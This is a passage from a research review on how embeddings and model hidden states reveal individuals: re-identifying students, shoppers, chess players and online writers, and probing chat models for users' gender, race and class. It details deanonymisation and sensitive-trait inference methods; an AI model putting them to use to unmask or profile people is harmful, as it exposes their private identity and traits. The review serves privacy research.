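Ross and colleagues ran one test in which they predicted students' later work from their earlier work. They used students who were absent from the training data and had between 20 and 200 traces. For each student, they fitted only the student-specific numbers to the earliest one to ten traces, kept the rest of the model frozen, and tested the model on the remaining traces.

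One trace brought the generated programs closer to the student's real ones, and the improvement levelled off after about four traces. Predictions of the year improved sharply at first and then levelled off. Predictions of how many attempts a student would make also improved. For comments and backtracking, the gains were slight and ended after about two traces. This is some evidence that the vectors capture lasting habits, but for backtracking the evidence is much weaker than the probe results alone would suggest.

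The average Pencil Code user has fewer than three traces, which is within the range where fitting a vector already helped. This matters for privacy because someone with the model can start building a vector for a person who has only a short history and wasn't in the original training data.

The researchers also tested whether changing the vector changes what the model does. They had the model continue traces from programs that failed to run, all written by students held out of training. The full-trace model reached a working program at least 60% of the time, compared with 39–45% for the model trained on synthetic traces. They then replaced the student's vector with that of a "strong student", chosen for completing many programs with very little backtracking. With this change, the full-trace model produced working programs more often, but its final programs were less similar to the ones the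 students had written. A tutoring tool built this way might fix more of a student's errors, but its code might also be less like the student's.

The swap shows that the model uses the vector, but it replaces all of the vector's numbers at once. The improvement could therefore come from information about backtracking, the strong student's usual assignments, or anything else that distinguishes that student. If the held-out students' own vectors had not been trained, part of the improvement may also come from replacing them with a trained one.

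### Shoppers as mixtures of habits

Pencil Code's student vectors come out of training, and there is no simple formula for what they contain. For pooled embeddings there is one, which generalises the earlier example of dog lovers and new parents. Kozaczuk and colleagues, a team at Amazon, assume K behaviour patterns, or modes, each with its own distribution of purchases p_k(z). A shopper draws each purchase from one of the modes, choosing mode k with probability w_k. The shopper's purchases then follow

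p(z) = Σ w_k p_k(z), with the w_k adding up to 1

Let f(z) be the embedding of a purchase. The shopper's vector u is the mean of f(z) over T purchases. If d_k is the average embedding of purchases from mode k alone, then the expected value of u is

E[u] = Σ w_k d_k

because the average of a mixture is the mixture of the averages. The weights are the shopper's tendencies.

Take embeddings with two numbers, and let the average coffee purchase be (3, 1) and the average gardening purchase (1, 2). A shopper who buys 60% coffee products and 40% gardening products has an expected vector of

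0.6 × (3, 1) + 0.4 × (1, 2) = (2.2, 1.4)

A linear probe with weights (0.4, −0.2) and no bias recovers the coffee share, because 0.4 × 2.2 − 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.6. The same weights give 1 for a pure coffee buyer and 0 for a pure gardener.

Recovery is much less reliable when two modes are similar. If the gardener is replaced with a "home barista" whose average purchase is (2.8, 1.2), the probe needs weights of 2.5 and −2.5 and a bias of −4 to separate the two types of coffee buyer. An error of 0.1 in the first number then shifts the estimated share by 0.25, compared with 0.04 for the gardener.

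Such errors are unavoidable because the formula for u holds only on average. With 10 purchases, the fraction that comes from a 60% mode typically differs from 60% by about 15 percentage points, and with 55 purchases by about 7.

A linear probe needs labelled shoppers, and a company may have none. Kozaczuk and colleagues instead used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a list of directions and rebuilds each vector from a few of them. Training minimises

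‖û − u‖² + λ Σ ŵ_j

where û is the rebuilt vector and the ŵ_j are the non-negative amounts of each direction. The second term pushes most of these amounts to zero, which suits shoppers who have only a few modes each. A language model then names each direction by comparing the histories of 10 people who score high on it with those of 10 who don't.

The first test used 100,000 simulated shoppers, each with two to six of the 75 modes. The autoencoder found directions in a trained transformer's embeddings that closely matched 73 of the modes. It was less accurate at estimating how much of an individual shopper's behaviour each mode, such as "new parent", explained. Its estimated mixtures had an average cosine similarity of 0.58 with the true ones, compared with 0.78 for the best linear fit, which was trained on the true mixtures.

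Compression also removes information about individuals. When the researchers trained a transformer that represented each shopper with only 64 numbers, fewer than the number of modes, the best linear fit reached only 0.58. These results come from shoppers who satisfy the mixture assumption by design, because a language model wrote their purchase histories from assigned proportions.

### Real shoppers and film viewers

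The US consumers' survey answers provide a better test. Kozaczuk and colleagues counted each person's purchases in 1,864 product categories over six-month periods and compressed the counts to 128 numbers. They then ran the autoencoder and used plain-language descriptions, such as "new parents", to search for groups of people. Another language model picked the named directions that fitted the description, and the system ranked people by their scores on those directions. The system was never trained on survey answers.

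For the two life events, becoming a parent and moving house, the top of the ranking contained on average 5.3 times as many true cases as a random selection of the same size. Of the 4,373 people tested, 226 (5.2%) were new parents and 21.5% were movers. Even a perfect ranking would find only 4.7 times as many movers as random selection, so for the average to be 5.3, the figure for new parents must be about 6 or higher. Roughly 30% or more of the 226 people ranked highest as new parents were therefore identified correctly. That is far too unreliable for a decision about any one person, but it would be useful to an advertiser.

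The same dataset gives some evidence that people's tendencies last. For six interests, including gardening, coffee and pets, the researchers ranked people using only purchases made before 2021 and checked the ranking against what they bought later. The average AUC was 0.705, and the top of the ranking contained 1.93 times as many true cases as expected by chance. This tests the embedding on behaviour that was not used to build it, unlike an average over a student's training traces.

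Their other real dataset, MovieLens, contains a million film ratings from 6,040 people. Most of the tests on it are less informative here, because a person counted as, say, a Hitchcock fan after watching at least three matching titles, and the embedding was made from a history that included those titles. But MovieLens users also reported their age, gender and occupation. For 14 such labels, the AUC was only 0.58 to 0.60, depending on the encoder. A search that compared the description with embeddings of the film titles scored 0.54. Film histories evidently contain some information about these attributes, and a probe trained on labelled users might extract more of it than a search that uses no labelled users.

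Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that their method makes it easier to infer sensitive traits, such as recent life events, from embeddings. Anyone who has the embeddings and the histories of the example users needed to label the directions could do this. Someone with only the embeddings could still find directions in them, but would need another way to tell that one of them represents "new parent".

### Individual style in games

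Chess is well suited to studying individual style because the rules are fixed and some people have played thousands of recorded games. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to turn each game into a vector of 512 numbers, so that games by one player are close together and far from other players' games. Each player is represented by the average of their game vectors. To identify an unknown player from 100 games, the method averages the vectors for those games and picks the candidate with the most similar average. This is a nearest-neighbour method like the one used to identify who wrote scientific abstracts, and the transformer is trained directly to tell players apart.

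Chess players tend to memorise a few openings and repeat them, so openings can identify a player much as topic can identify a writer. With complete games, the method identified 98% of players among 2,844 candidates, but a simple count of five opening moves per game was enough to identify 93%. When the researchers discarded everything before move 15, accuracy fell to 24% for the count and 86% for the method. Differences in skill don't explain the method's accuracy either, because it was 92.6% among players with similar ratings.

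Cutting the opening moves doesn't remove all of their influence, because the position at move 15 depends on the opening. The resulting vectors still grouped players by their favourite first moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also split a player's games as White by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. On average, the vectors for the two sets of games were as far apart as those of two different players. Someone could therefore make a second account harder to identify by playing different openings on it.

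The accuracy also depends on who the candidates are. It was 54% among 41,184 players, again with the openings excluded, and 31% among 2,157 top-ranked players, using a model trained only on amateurs' games. The researchers split each player's games at random, so the known and unknown games could come from the same evening. Accuracy might be lower in a test on games played years later.

Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, learned a vector of 256 numbers for each of 47,864 chess players, which makes their study the closest parallel to Pencil Code. The vector controls how strongly the model uses each of a shared set of small add-on modules when it predicts that player's moves. To identify an unknown player, they fitted a new vector to 100 games and looked for the most similar stored vector. This correctly identified 94.4% of 10,000 players.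 In Rocket League, a video game in which cars play football, the same approach identified 86.7% of players from 2,000 candidates.

Learning about individual players raised the chess model's accuracy at predicting moves only from 54.4% to 59.0%. Knowing who is playing usually doesn't change the prediction. But a hundred games contain thousands of moves, so small differences between players that barely help predict a single move can together identify a player with near certainty.

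Omi and colleagues also tested whether the vectors are consistent. They divided the games of 50 players into separate batches, each covering a wide range of dates and opponents, and learned a vector from each batch. Vectors from the same player were far more similar to each other than to those of other players. Pencil Code's probe results lack such a check. Omi and colleagues then merged the games of two players, and the resulting vector was close to the average of the two players' vectors, much as the mixture formula for shoppers would predict. If student vectors behave the same way, the vector for a shared classroom login may not describe any individual student in the class.

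Their steering experiment was more targeted than the "strong student" swap. To make players rely more on their pair of bishops, for example, they computed

Δ = (mean vector of players who do this a lot) − (mean vector of all players)

and added Δ to the vectors of 2,000 random players. The simulated players then scored higher on bishop play, with modest changes in other aspects of their style. Since each player keeps their own vector and only one direction changes, this is better evidence that the model uses information about a specific tendency.

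Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, tested whether such vectors work for opponents that were not in their training data. He learned vectors for eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen, only from their games against players outside the group. He then compared simulated games among the eight with 1,609 real ones. One of his two main methods reproduced the real mix of openings much better than a generic model of elite play. Of the 40,320 ways to assign the eight vectors to the eight players, the correct one gave the closest match. The same method hardly improved the simulated game results, so the player-specific information that carried over was mostly about openings.

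*Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reports modelling an individual's chess play from 20 games, where earlier methods needed at least 5,000.

### Recognising an account and naming a person

A probe that predicts a habit accurately can still be almost useless for finding the person. Picking one out of Pencil Code's 1.3 million usernames takes log₂(1,300,000) ≈ 20.3 bits of information, where one bit halves the number of candidates. Suppose that a probe's estimate of a student's backtracking has a correlation of r = 0.5 with the true rate, and that both follow a bell curve. The estimate then provides

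−½ log₂(1 − r²) = −½ log₂(0.75) ≈ 0.21 bits

At that rate, it would take nearly 100 estimates of unrelated habits to identify one student. The chess methods succeed because they compare whole vectors, which combine many small regularities from thousands of moves.

The unknown player in the chess tests was always among the candidates, so the results don't show how well the method works when the right player may be missing. A method that picks the nearest vector will return somebody even then. A correct match identifies only an account. It reveals a name if the account is under a real name, or if someone can connect it to outside records. McIlroy-Young and colleagues give the example of a player with a public account and an anonymous one, where linking the two identifies the person. Their dataset has no information on gender or nationality, so they couldn't test whether the vectors reveal those.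 *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues, 2026) found demographic information in embeddings built to recognise people by behaviour such as voice or typing.

Behavioural records can also contain names. Pencil Code replaced user IDs with random ones before the analysis, but some assignments ask students to draw their own name on the screen. When Ross and colleagues checked 2,000 log entries that contained longer strings or comments, they flagged 347 possible names (a few were false alarms, such as "cookie"). They trained the models in their published results on code that still contained the names. A student's vector could contain information about the student's name, because making that name more likely improves the model's predictions of that student's code. For the public dataset, they removed names and web links and dropped the name-drawing assignments.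 They still restricted access, because all the code under one ID might reveal who wrote it.

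## Evidence from writing style

Writers differ in habits they rarely think about, such as sentence length, punctuation and the use of function words (words like "the", "of" and "we", whose role is mostly grammatical). Stylometry is the statistical study of these habits. In 1963 Mosteller and Wallace used function words to study who wrote the disputed *Federalist* papers.

Researchers who use counts have to decide in advance what to count. Many recent systems instead use an encoder trained to produce authorship embeddings, which place texts by the same person close together, as McIlroy-Young and colleagues did with chess games. To identify a writer, researchers then only need to search for the most similar known author.

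### Contrastive training

Contrastive training teaches an encoder to do this by comparing passages. Each example has an anchor passage a, a positive p by the same author and a negative n by someone else. A function s scores how similar two passages are, based on their embeddings. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, studied encoders trained with the InfoNCE loss:

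L = −log [ exp(s(a, p)/τ) / ( exp(s(a, p)/τ) + Σ exp(s(a, n)/τ) ) ]

The sum runs over all the negatives in the current training batch. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the positive when picking out the text by the same author as the anchor from the whole batch. The loss is small when this probability is near 1. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in scores affect the probability.

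For example, suppose τ is 0.5, the positive scores 0.8, and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1. Dividing each score by τ and exponentiating gives 4.95, 3.32 and 1.22, so the positive's probability is 4.95/9.49 = 0.52 and the loss is 0.65. Training then raises the positive's score and lowers the negatives' scores. The effect is stronger on the negative that scored 0.6, because its probability is 0.35, compared with 0.13 for the other. The encoder therefore learns mostly from passages by other people that it scores as similar to the anchor author's work.

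### One encoder, different ways of comparing

Such an encoder could learn to recognise topics instead of styles. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2024), in *HALvest-Contrastive*, tried to limit this with a dataset of academic papers. Each anchor passage is paired with a positive passage from a different paper by the same group of co-authors and a negative passage from the same discipline. A search method that only matches words ranked the positive above the negative 79% of the time when both same-author passages could come from one paper, and 68% when they had to come from different papers. Guessing would give 50%, so the design weakens topic clues but doesn't remove them.

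The 2026 study compared encoders that all started from ModernBERT, a pretrained text encoder, and trained on this dataset with the same loss. They differed in how they computed the similarity score:

- Mean pooling averages the hidden states of all the tokens in a passage into one embedding of 768 numbers. The score is the cosine similarity of two such embeddings.
- Token-by-token comparison, or late interaction, keeps a separate vector for every token. It finds the best match in the other passage for each of the anchor's tokens and adds up the similarities, s(a, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, hⱼ).
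- A third version averages each pair of neighbouring tokens before matching.

Recall at 20 is the share of searches in which the correct passage is among the 20 most similar. The table also includes E5, an off-the-shelf search encoder with no training on authorship.

| Encoder and comparison | Recall at 20 | Recall at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, mean pooling | 0.121 | 0.294 |
| Trained, token by token | 0.485 | 0.678 |
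| Trained, pairs of tokens | 0.497 | 0.700 |
| E5, mean pooling | 0.167 | 0.269 |

Token-by-token comparison finds the right passage four times as often as mean pooling. Oddly, the encoder trained with mean pooling did worse at 20 than E5, which had no authorship training. On fan fiction, the mean-pooling encoder picked the right passage 52% of the time, compared with 63% for E5, 72% for the token-by-token encoder, and 50% for guessing.

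The temperature may explain part of the fourfold gap by favouring token-by-token comparison. The *HALvest-Contrastive* paper explains that a τ of 0.5 suits the large scores of that method, and that search encoders typically use 0.05 to 0.1. The mean-pooled encoder's score is a single cosine, which can't exceed 1. Even if the positive scores 1 and all 256 negatives score 0, the positive's probability at τ = 0.5 is only e²/(e² + 256), or about 3%, so training gives the encoder little reward for the right answer. A token-by-token score sums more than 100 cosines. With 130 tokens, an average advantage of 0.05 per token would bring the probability above 99%. A fairer test would tune the temperature for each method.

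### Style features at every layer

Kulumba and colleagues then asked whether the better encoders had learned more about style. They trained linear probes on 10,000 passages and tested them on another 2,000. The probes used the average hidden state at each of 23 layers to predict nine kinds of feature, including word length, punctuation, function words and hedging phrases. The results were almost the same for every encoder. For all four, including E5, the probes at the best layer explained 58% of the variance in average word length and 49–50% of the variance in how often a passage used "we".

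So an encoder not trained on authorship already represents these writing habits in a form that a linear probe can recover. But they are simple properties of the input that anyone with the text could count exactly, and a network with random weights might also preserve some of them.

The probes worked on averaged hidden states, so the habits they detected survive averaging. Either mean pooling loses something else, or the similarity score gives these habits too little weight. Kulumba and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, that the encoders hold similar stylistic information but differ in how the scoring method uses it. An experiment in the *HALvest-Contrastive* paper suggests this is incomplete. When Kulumba and colleagues compared hidden states token by token for the encoder trained with mean pooling, recall at 20 rose only from 0.121 to 0.147. If the encoders differed only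 in the final comparison, changing that comparison should have closed much more of the gap. Training with different scores probably produced different hidden states, in ways that the nine kinds of feature don't capture.

### Patching hidden states

Probes can't tell which hidden states affect the similarity score. To test this, Kulumba and colleagues used patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. They had 148 triplets of passages, each about 130 tokens long. For each triplet and each layer, the procedure was:

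1. Run the encoder on the positive and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the negative, which normally gets a lower similarity score with the anchor.
3. Run it on the negative again, but at the chosen layer replace the hidden states with those saved from the positive. Let the remaining layers continue from there.
4. Check whether the model now produces the ranking it should, with the same-author passage on top.

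If a swap at layer 12 restores the correct ranking and a swap at layer 5 doesn't, the authorship information has presumably come together somewhere in between. The researchers put this point at the first layer where the swap gave the correct ranking in more than 75% of triplets. It was layer 10 for mean pooling, layer 16 for token-by-token comparison and layer 15 for pairs. (The mean-pooling model here was a variant that also learns how to weight the encoder's layers.)

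They had predicted this order from how each score distributes the training signal. Under mean pooling, each token in a passage of m tokens receives 1/m of the signal, and the encoder must coordinate the hidden states across the passage so that their average points to the author. They expected this coordination to happen in early layers. Token-by-token comparison sends the signal only to the best-matching tokens, so the encoder can keep refining individual tokens into the late layers. Snapshots from training fit this account fairly well. In the mean-pooling model, the crucial point moved from layer 15 at step 3,000 to layer 9 by the end. The token-by-token model relied for a while on layers 5 to 10, perhaps because it was matching identical words, and later shifted to layer 19 and above.

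Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as becoming "causally necessary" at these depths, but restoring hidden states can show only that the states are sufficient for the right ranking. To show necessity, the researchers would have to remove the states and see the ranking fail.

The paper also doesn't fully specify the swap. If the swap had replaced every hidden state at a layer, the later layers would have computed almost exactly what they computed for the positive, and the ranking would have recovered at any layer. Recovery depended on the layer, so the swap must have left something out. The six-layer difference is evidence that the encoders work differently, but the exact depths are hard to interpret.

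The sample is also small. The triplets come from ten groups of authors, and patching used only those the model had already ranked correctly. When the negative shared a co-author with the anchor, the models got 34–44% of triplets wrong, which left about 30 for the analysis.

### What pooling means for stored embeddings

The E5 result matters most for the messaging service that kept its embeddings. The same-author passage was the closer match under E5 in 79% of triplets, compared with 68% for word matching on an earlier version of the dataset. A company that computes embeddings only for search may therefore be storing evidence of who wrote each text.

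A system that stores embeddings will keep less evidence of writing style if it stores one averaged vector per message instead of one per token. By the data-processing inequality, an average can't contain more information about the author than the vectors used to compute it. E5's recall at 20 was 0.167 with averaged vectors and 0.203 token by token, a modest difference for an encoder with no authorship training.

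These results come from academic prose, which follows strict conventions, and only about half of the triplets have a single author. Messages and online comments are less uniform and usually have one writer, so they could be easier to attribute, though they are shorter.

### Reviewers, bloggers and Reddit users

*You Are What You Write* (Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia, 2022) tested embeddings of consumer reviews from Trustpilot. A small neural network, rather than a linear probe, predicted each reviewer's gender, country and age band from existing models' embeddings. It did not identify individual reviewers, although the published version's title refers to "author re-identification". The table gives the network's accuracy on English reviews with GloVe, an older set of word embeddings, and with RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer.

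| Attribute | Always guessing the most common label | GloVe | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.7% | 74.9% | 80.2% |
| Country | 75.5% | 73.2% | 81.1% |
| Age band | 59.9% | 75.2% | 81.1% |

The guessing column gives the scores of the weakest model in the study, which match those of a classifier that gives everybody the same label. The RoBERTa embeddings improved on guessing by 26 points for gender but by under 6 for country, although the three RoBERTa figures are similar. The researchers split the data by the similarity of the texts and don't mention keeping each reviewer on one side of the split, so the models could have scored higher by recognising individual reviewers. Some of the gender labels were guessed from first names.

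In *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025) tested re-identification itself by searching for Reddit users among 111,396 candidates with 16 comments each. SBERT, a general-purpose text encoder, placed the right user among the eight most similar candidates in 15% of searches, compared with 0.007% for random ranking. LUAR, an encoder trained contrastively on Reddit authors, did so in 82%. LUAR represents a whole set of comments with a single vector, so pooling comments offers little protection when the encoder is well trained to identify authors.

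Both figures reflect topic as well as style, because Reddit users return to the same subjects. Two encoders designed to capture style separately from content identified the right user only 8% and 9% of the time, less often than SBERT. This suggests that topic plays a large role, although these encoders may also just be weaker. Style and topic may not be fully separable. *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which many supposedly topic-neutral style features turned out to vary with topic.

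A search also returns people who didn't write the text, and it returns some of them more often than others. With SBERT, one Reddit user appeared in the top ten 39 times as often as random ranking would predict. Users whose embeddings lie near the average of all users were generally more likely to be falsely matched, so an investigator relying on these searches would keep coming across the same innocent people.

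### Pool size and amount of text

Suppose the right person's embedding is more similar to the unknown text than 99% of other people's embeddings are. In a pool of 250, two or three others will rank higher, so the right person makes the top eight. In a pool of 68,000, about 680 others will rank higher, and making the top eight would require beating about 99.99% of the pool.

More text helps because averaging cancels out the quirks of individual texts. If those quirks were independent, the average of 16 comments would have a quarter of the random variation of a single comment.

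The following results all use LUAR embeddings and give the share of searches that placed the right author in the top eight. The 250-person rows come from *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026), which used the same number of known and unknown texts for each person. The 68,000-person row comes from *Keep It Private* (Bao and Carpuat, 2024), and its one-comment figure is given as Ma and colleagues quote it.

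| Texts and candidates | 1 text | 2 texts | 4 texts | 8 texts | 16 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, 250 | 45.6% | 81.2% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Blog posts, 250 | 52.4% | 72.4% | 91.2% | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| Reddit comments, 68,000 | 2% | – | – | – | 93% |
| Reddit comments, 111,396 | – | – | – | – | 82% |

A larger pool of candidates protects people who have posted once much more than people who post regularly. With one text per person, increasing the pool from 250 candidates to 68,000 lowers the success rate from 45.6% to 2%. With 16 texts per person, the rate falls only from 100% to 93%.

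The datasets differ in more than size, so comparing the rows doesn't isolate the effect of size. The posts in the first row average about 220 tokens and are all about money troubles, which makes their topics more alike than usual but may also lead people to retell their own circumstances. Bao and Carpuat searched for only 100 authors, so their 93% has a margin of error of about five points.

Older methods based on counted features show a similar decline in accuracy as the number of candidate authors grows. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) cites a 2008 study in which such methods picked the right author from 50 candidates over 90% of the time, and a 2012 study in which they picked the right author from 100,000 candidates 25% of the time.

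The kind of text can matter more than the number of candidate authors. LUAR did worse on 20,000 fan fiction writers than on the much larger pool of Reddit users, perhaps because it was trained on Reddit. It ranked the right fan fiction writer in the top eight 53% of the time. Miralles-González and colleagues tested another contrastive encoder, STAR, which identified the right author for 57–76% of texts in three fiction collections but only 18% of corporate emails. The email dataset is also noisier than the others and contains some erroneous messages.

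Adding more texts eventually stops improving accuracy much. In *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation*, accuracy on Reddit has little room left to improve after four posts. *Foundational Study on Authorship Attribution of Japanese Web Reviews for Actor Analysis* (2026) also found diminishing returns from extra posts, in reviews with a median length of 50 to 60 characters.

The length of a single passage has a similar effect. On the academic papers, Kulumba and colleagues found that lengthening passages from two sentences to ten raised recall at 20 from 0.060 to 0.246 with mean pooling, and from 0.280 to 0.740 with a token-by-token encoder. The token-by-token encoder did better with two sentences than the mean-pooled one did with ten.

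Chatbots can also identify authors directly from raw text, so having only one short text available may not keep people anonymous for much longer. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 31% of the Reddit comments for which it gave an answer.

### Prompts to chatbots

*PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) studied 20,680 prompts, 20 from each of 1,034 users, and reports strong performance at identifying who wrote them, even though people write to chatbots in short, practical messages that might leave less room for style. Features based on word choice identified users significantly better than encoders built to represent meaning. A company that stores only embeddings from such encoders may therefore keep less identifying information than the prompts contain. Users' styles were distinctive but changed with context,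 so it may be hard to match a person's coding questions to their recipe requests.

A smaller test in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) supports this. A chatbot read a conversation and had to choose which of four others came from the same user. It was right for 44% of 147 users, compared with 25% for guessing, though four is a small number of candidates.

Chat records also make it hard to know who the user was. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) introduces a benchmark based on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and defines a user by a scrambled internet address plus the browser's language and software settings. Someone who switches from a laptop to a phone becomes two users, and a correct match between the two would count as an error. Colleagues who share a connection and have identical browser settings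 would count as one user, like the classes that shared a Pencil Code login.

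## Evidence from the hidden states of chat models

A chatbot can give better advice if it adapts to the person asking, so its hidden states may contain estimates of that person's attributes as well as traces of their writing style. Much of the research on this question builds on or responds to a 2024 test by Chen and colleagues. They had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations with invented users, averaging 7.5 turns each. For a male user, for example, they told the model to make the conversation reflect his gender and to be creative with the topics.

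Chen and colleagues then trained linear probes on the hidden states of LLaMa2Chat-13B to predict the attribute named in the instructions. Age had four categories, from under 13 to over 64. Gender had two, and education and socioeconomic status had three each. The researchers initially included a non-binary category but dropped it because of problems such as conversations that confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

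The researchers trained two kinds of probe. Reading probes used the hidden state after the added words "I think the age of this user is" (or the equivalent for another attribute). Control probes, built for steering the model, used the hidden state at the end of the user's last message, without the added words. On the 20% of conversations held out for testing, the reading probes were 94–98% accurate at their best layers and the control probes 91–96%.

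Probe accuracy generally rose with depth, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. But accuracy would also rise in a model that only collected the user's words. Before the first layer, the hidden state at the final token represents only that token, which is the same in every conversation. The layers then add information about the user's words by copying it from earlier positions.

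### Word counts do almost as well

Garg tested how much of this accuracy the text alone could explain by training a baseline classifier on TF-IDF counts of words, word pairs and runs of two to four characters in the same conversations. The last column of the table gives the reading probes' improvement over this baseline as a share of the largest possible improvement, assuming a maximum score of 1. These shares were calculated from unrounded scores.

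| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Text baseline | Headroom recovered by reading probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | −0.24 |

All four reading probes score within the baseline's 95% confidence interval, and all four control probes score below the baseline. Because the headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08, the differences between the shares in the last column mean little.

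The words that reveal the attribute are in the invented users' messages, since the word-counting baseline still reached 0.91 to 0.98 when Garg removed the chatbot's replies. Some of these words may be conventions of the dataset rather than signs of the attribute. As a quality check, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 guess each user's age group. It agreed with the assigned group in only 88% of conversations, mostly because it confused neighbouring groups such as children and adolescents. The word-counting baseline reached 98%, probably because it had thousands of labelled examples showing how these two models write a "child" and an "adolescent" differently.

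Garg also trained the baseline on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's. Its accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. The released data contain no LLaMa2Chat conversations about education. Garg concludes that the baseline relies partly on the generating model's style. The results for age and socioeconomic status are consistent with this, since a baseline trained and tested on LLaMa2Chat's conversations reached 0.93 and 0.97. For gender, however, that baseline reached only 0.77, so training on GPT-3.5's conversations instead made almost no difference. Either LLaMa2Chat's invented men and women were harder to tell apart, or there were too few of them to learn from.

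Garg reports no probe scores for this harder test. If a gender probe trained on GPT-3.5's conversations still scored near 0.94 on LLaMa2Chat's, while a classifier using word counts fell to 0.76, that would be much better evidence that the model represents gender independently of one generator's wording.

LLaMa2Chat may still have a user model despite these results. As Garg points out, the generators wrote the attribute into the text on purpose, so a word counter would score highly whether or not the chat model infers anything about its users. Testing whether it does would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

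### Training on statements, testing on hints

Another solution is to train a probe on one kind of cue and test it on a different kind, so that the words it learned no longer help. Garg found that this works well for probes that detect whether a statement is true. A word-count classifier trained on comparisons between numbers scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish translations, no better than guessing, while the published probes scored 0.97.

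Bouchaud and Ramaciotti applied this approach to user attributes in four models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. For training, they wrote 2,500 short prompts in which users state that they are male or female, Black or White, and rich or poor. Each prompt also mentions someone with different attributes, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so that a probe can't succeed by detecting the word "rich" anywhere in the message. They translated a quarter of the prompts into ten other languages.

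On held-out prompts of this kind, the average AUC was at least 0.99 for the three larger models and 0.92 for the smallest, OLMo2-1B. These scores aren't very informative by themselves, because a classifier that counts word pairs could also learn that "I'm poor" describes the user. Applying the same probes to messages that state none of these attributes gives more interesting results.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took the 50 most common male and female first names in US census records and wrote 25 messages for each name, such as "My name's Connor, nice to meet you". In Magistral, a French model, the gender probe separated male from female names with an AUC of 0.989. The race probe separated surnames common among Black Americans from those common among White Americans with an AUC of 0.984. A word counter trained on sentences like "I'm a woman" could not infer a gender from "Connor", so the connection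 must come from what Magistral learned about names. The model evidently represents a user's implied gender in much the same direction as a stated one.

The results were similar for occupations, where the researchers compared the probes' readings for 50 jobs with official US workforce statistics. The gender reading had a strong rank correlation with a job's share of women in Qwen3 14B (0.866), GPT-OSS 20B (0.823) and Magistral (0.785). Social class readings correlated less strongly with hourly wages (0.701 for GPT-OSS, 0.430 for Magistral and 0.396 for Qwen).

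For tastes, the researchers used an earlier survey in which 398 Americans rated how strongly they associated 59 items, including sports, foods and vehicles, with each gender, race and class. The readings from GPT-OSS put pairs of items in the same order as the respondents 80.3% of the time for gender and race, and an average of 68.3% of the time for class. Guessing would give 50%. The class readings were close to guessing for clothes (51.2%) and music (52.6%), even though the researchers counted only pairs that the respondents clearly distinguished.

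These associations probably come from the training text. OLMo's training data is public, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could measure what share of the people it describes in each job were women. This share correlated at 0.795 with the gender that the probe read from OLMo when a user mentioned the job.

### What a stereotype says about one person

The previous experiment made comparisons only with population averages or other people's opinions. Its users were invented and had no real gender or income, so the scores don't measure how often a reading would be right about an individual.

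The difference can be large. Imagine a probe that reads occupations perfectly, so that its output for each job equals w, the exact share of women who do it. Its rank correlation with the official statistics would be 1. The best it can do for one worker is to guess the job's majority gender, which is right with probability max(w, 1 − w). If jobs are spread evenly between all-male and all-female, and each employs the same number of people, the average accuracy is

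∫₀¹ max(w, 1 − w) dw = 0.75

The perfect probe is therefore wrong about one worker in four. All of its errors concern people whose gender is in the minority in their job, and in evenly mixed jobs it does no better than chance. First names are much stronger evidence because most belong overwhelmingly to one gender. Tastes are probably weaker evidence, since the survey recorded what people associate with men and women, and many women like foods associated with men, such as steak.

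### When interests contradict a stated identity

Users also give conflicting evidence about themselves, for example by saying they are men and then asking for help with a hobby that the model associates with women. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) designed conversations to separate explicit statements from stereotyped cues. They argue that Chen and colleagues' data can't separate the two, because the models that generated it conveyed the assigned attribute mostly through stereotypes.

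The simulated user says hello, with or without stating an identity, and then asks six questions. Each question uses a fixed template with one item filled in, as in "I often eat miso soup, it's my favorite food." The researchers collected 404 foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits associated with particular groups, mostly from social science articles, along with a few neutral items such as bread and watching films. They trained probes only on the introductions, with an extra "no information" category for users who had not stated an identity, and then applied them at later points in the conversation.

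The table shows how often the probes assigned the user to a group after six questions when the user had not stated an identity. In each cell, the left figure is for neutral conversations and the right figure is for conversations full of items associated with that group.

| Items associated with | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 7.4% → 98.8% | 0% → 24.6% | 0% → 0% |
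| Hispanic people | 0% → 89.0% | 0% → 53.8% | 0% → 5.4% |
| Women | 35.6% → 92.6% | 0.1% → 20.0% | 0% → 0% |
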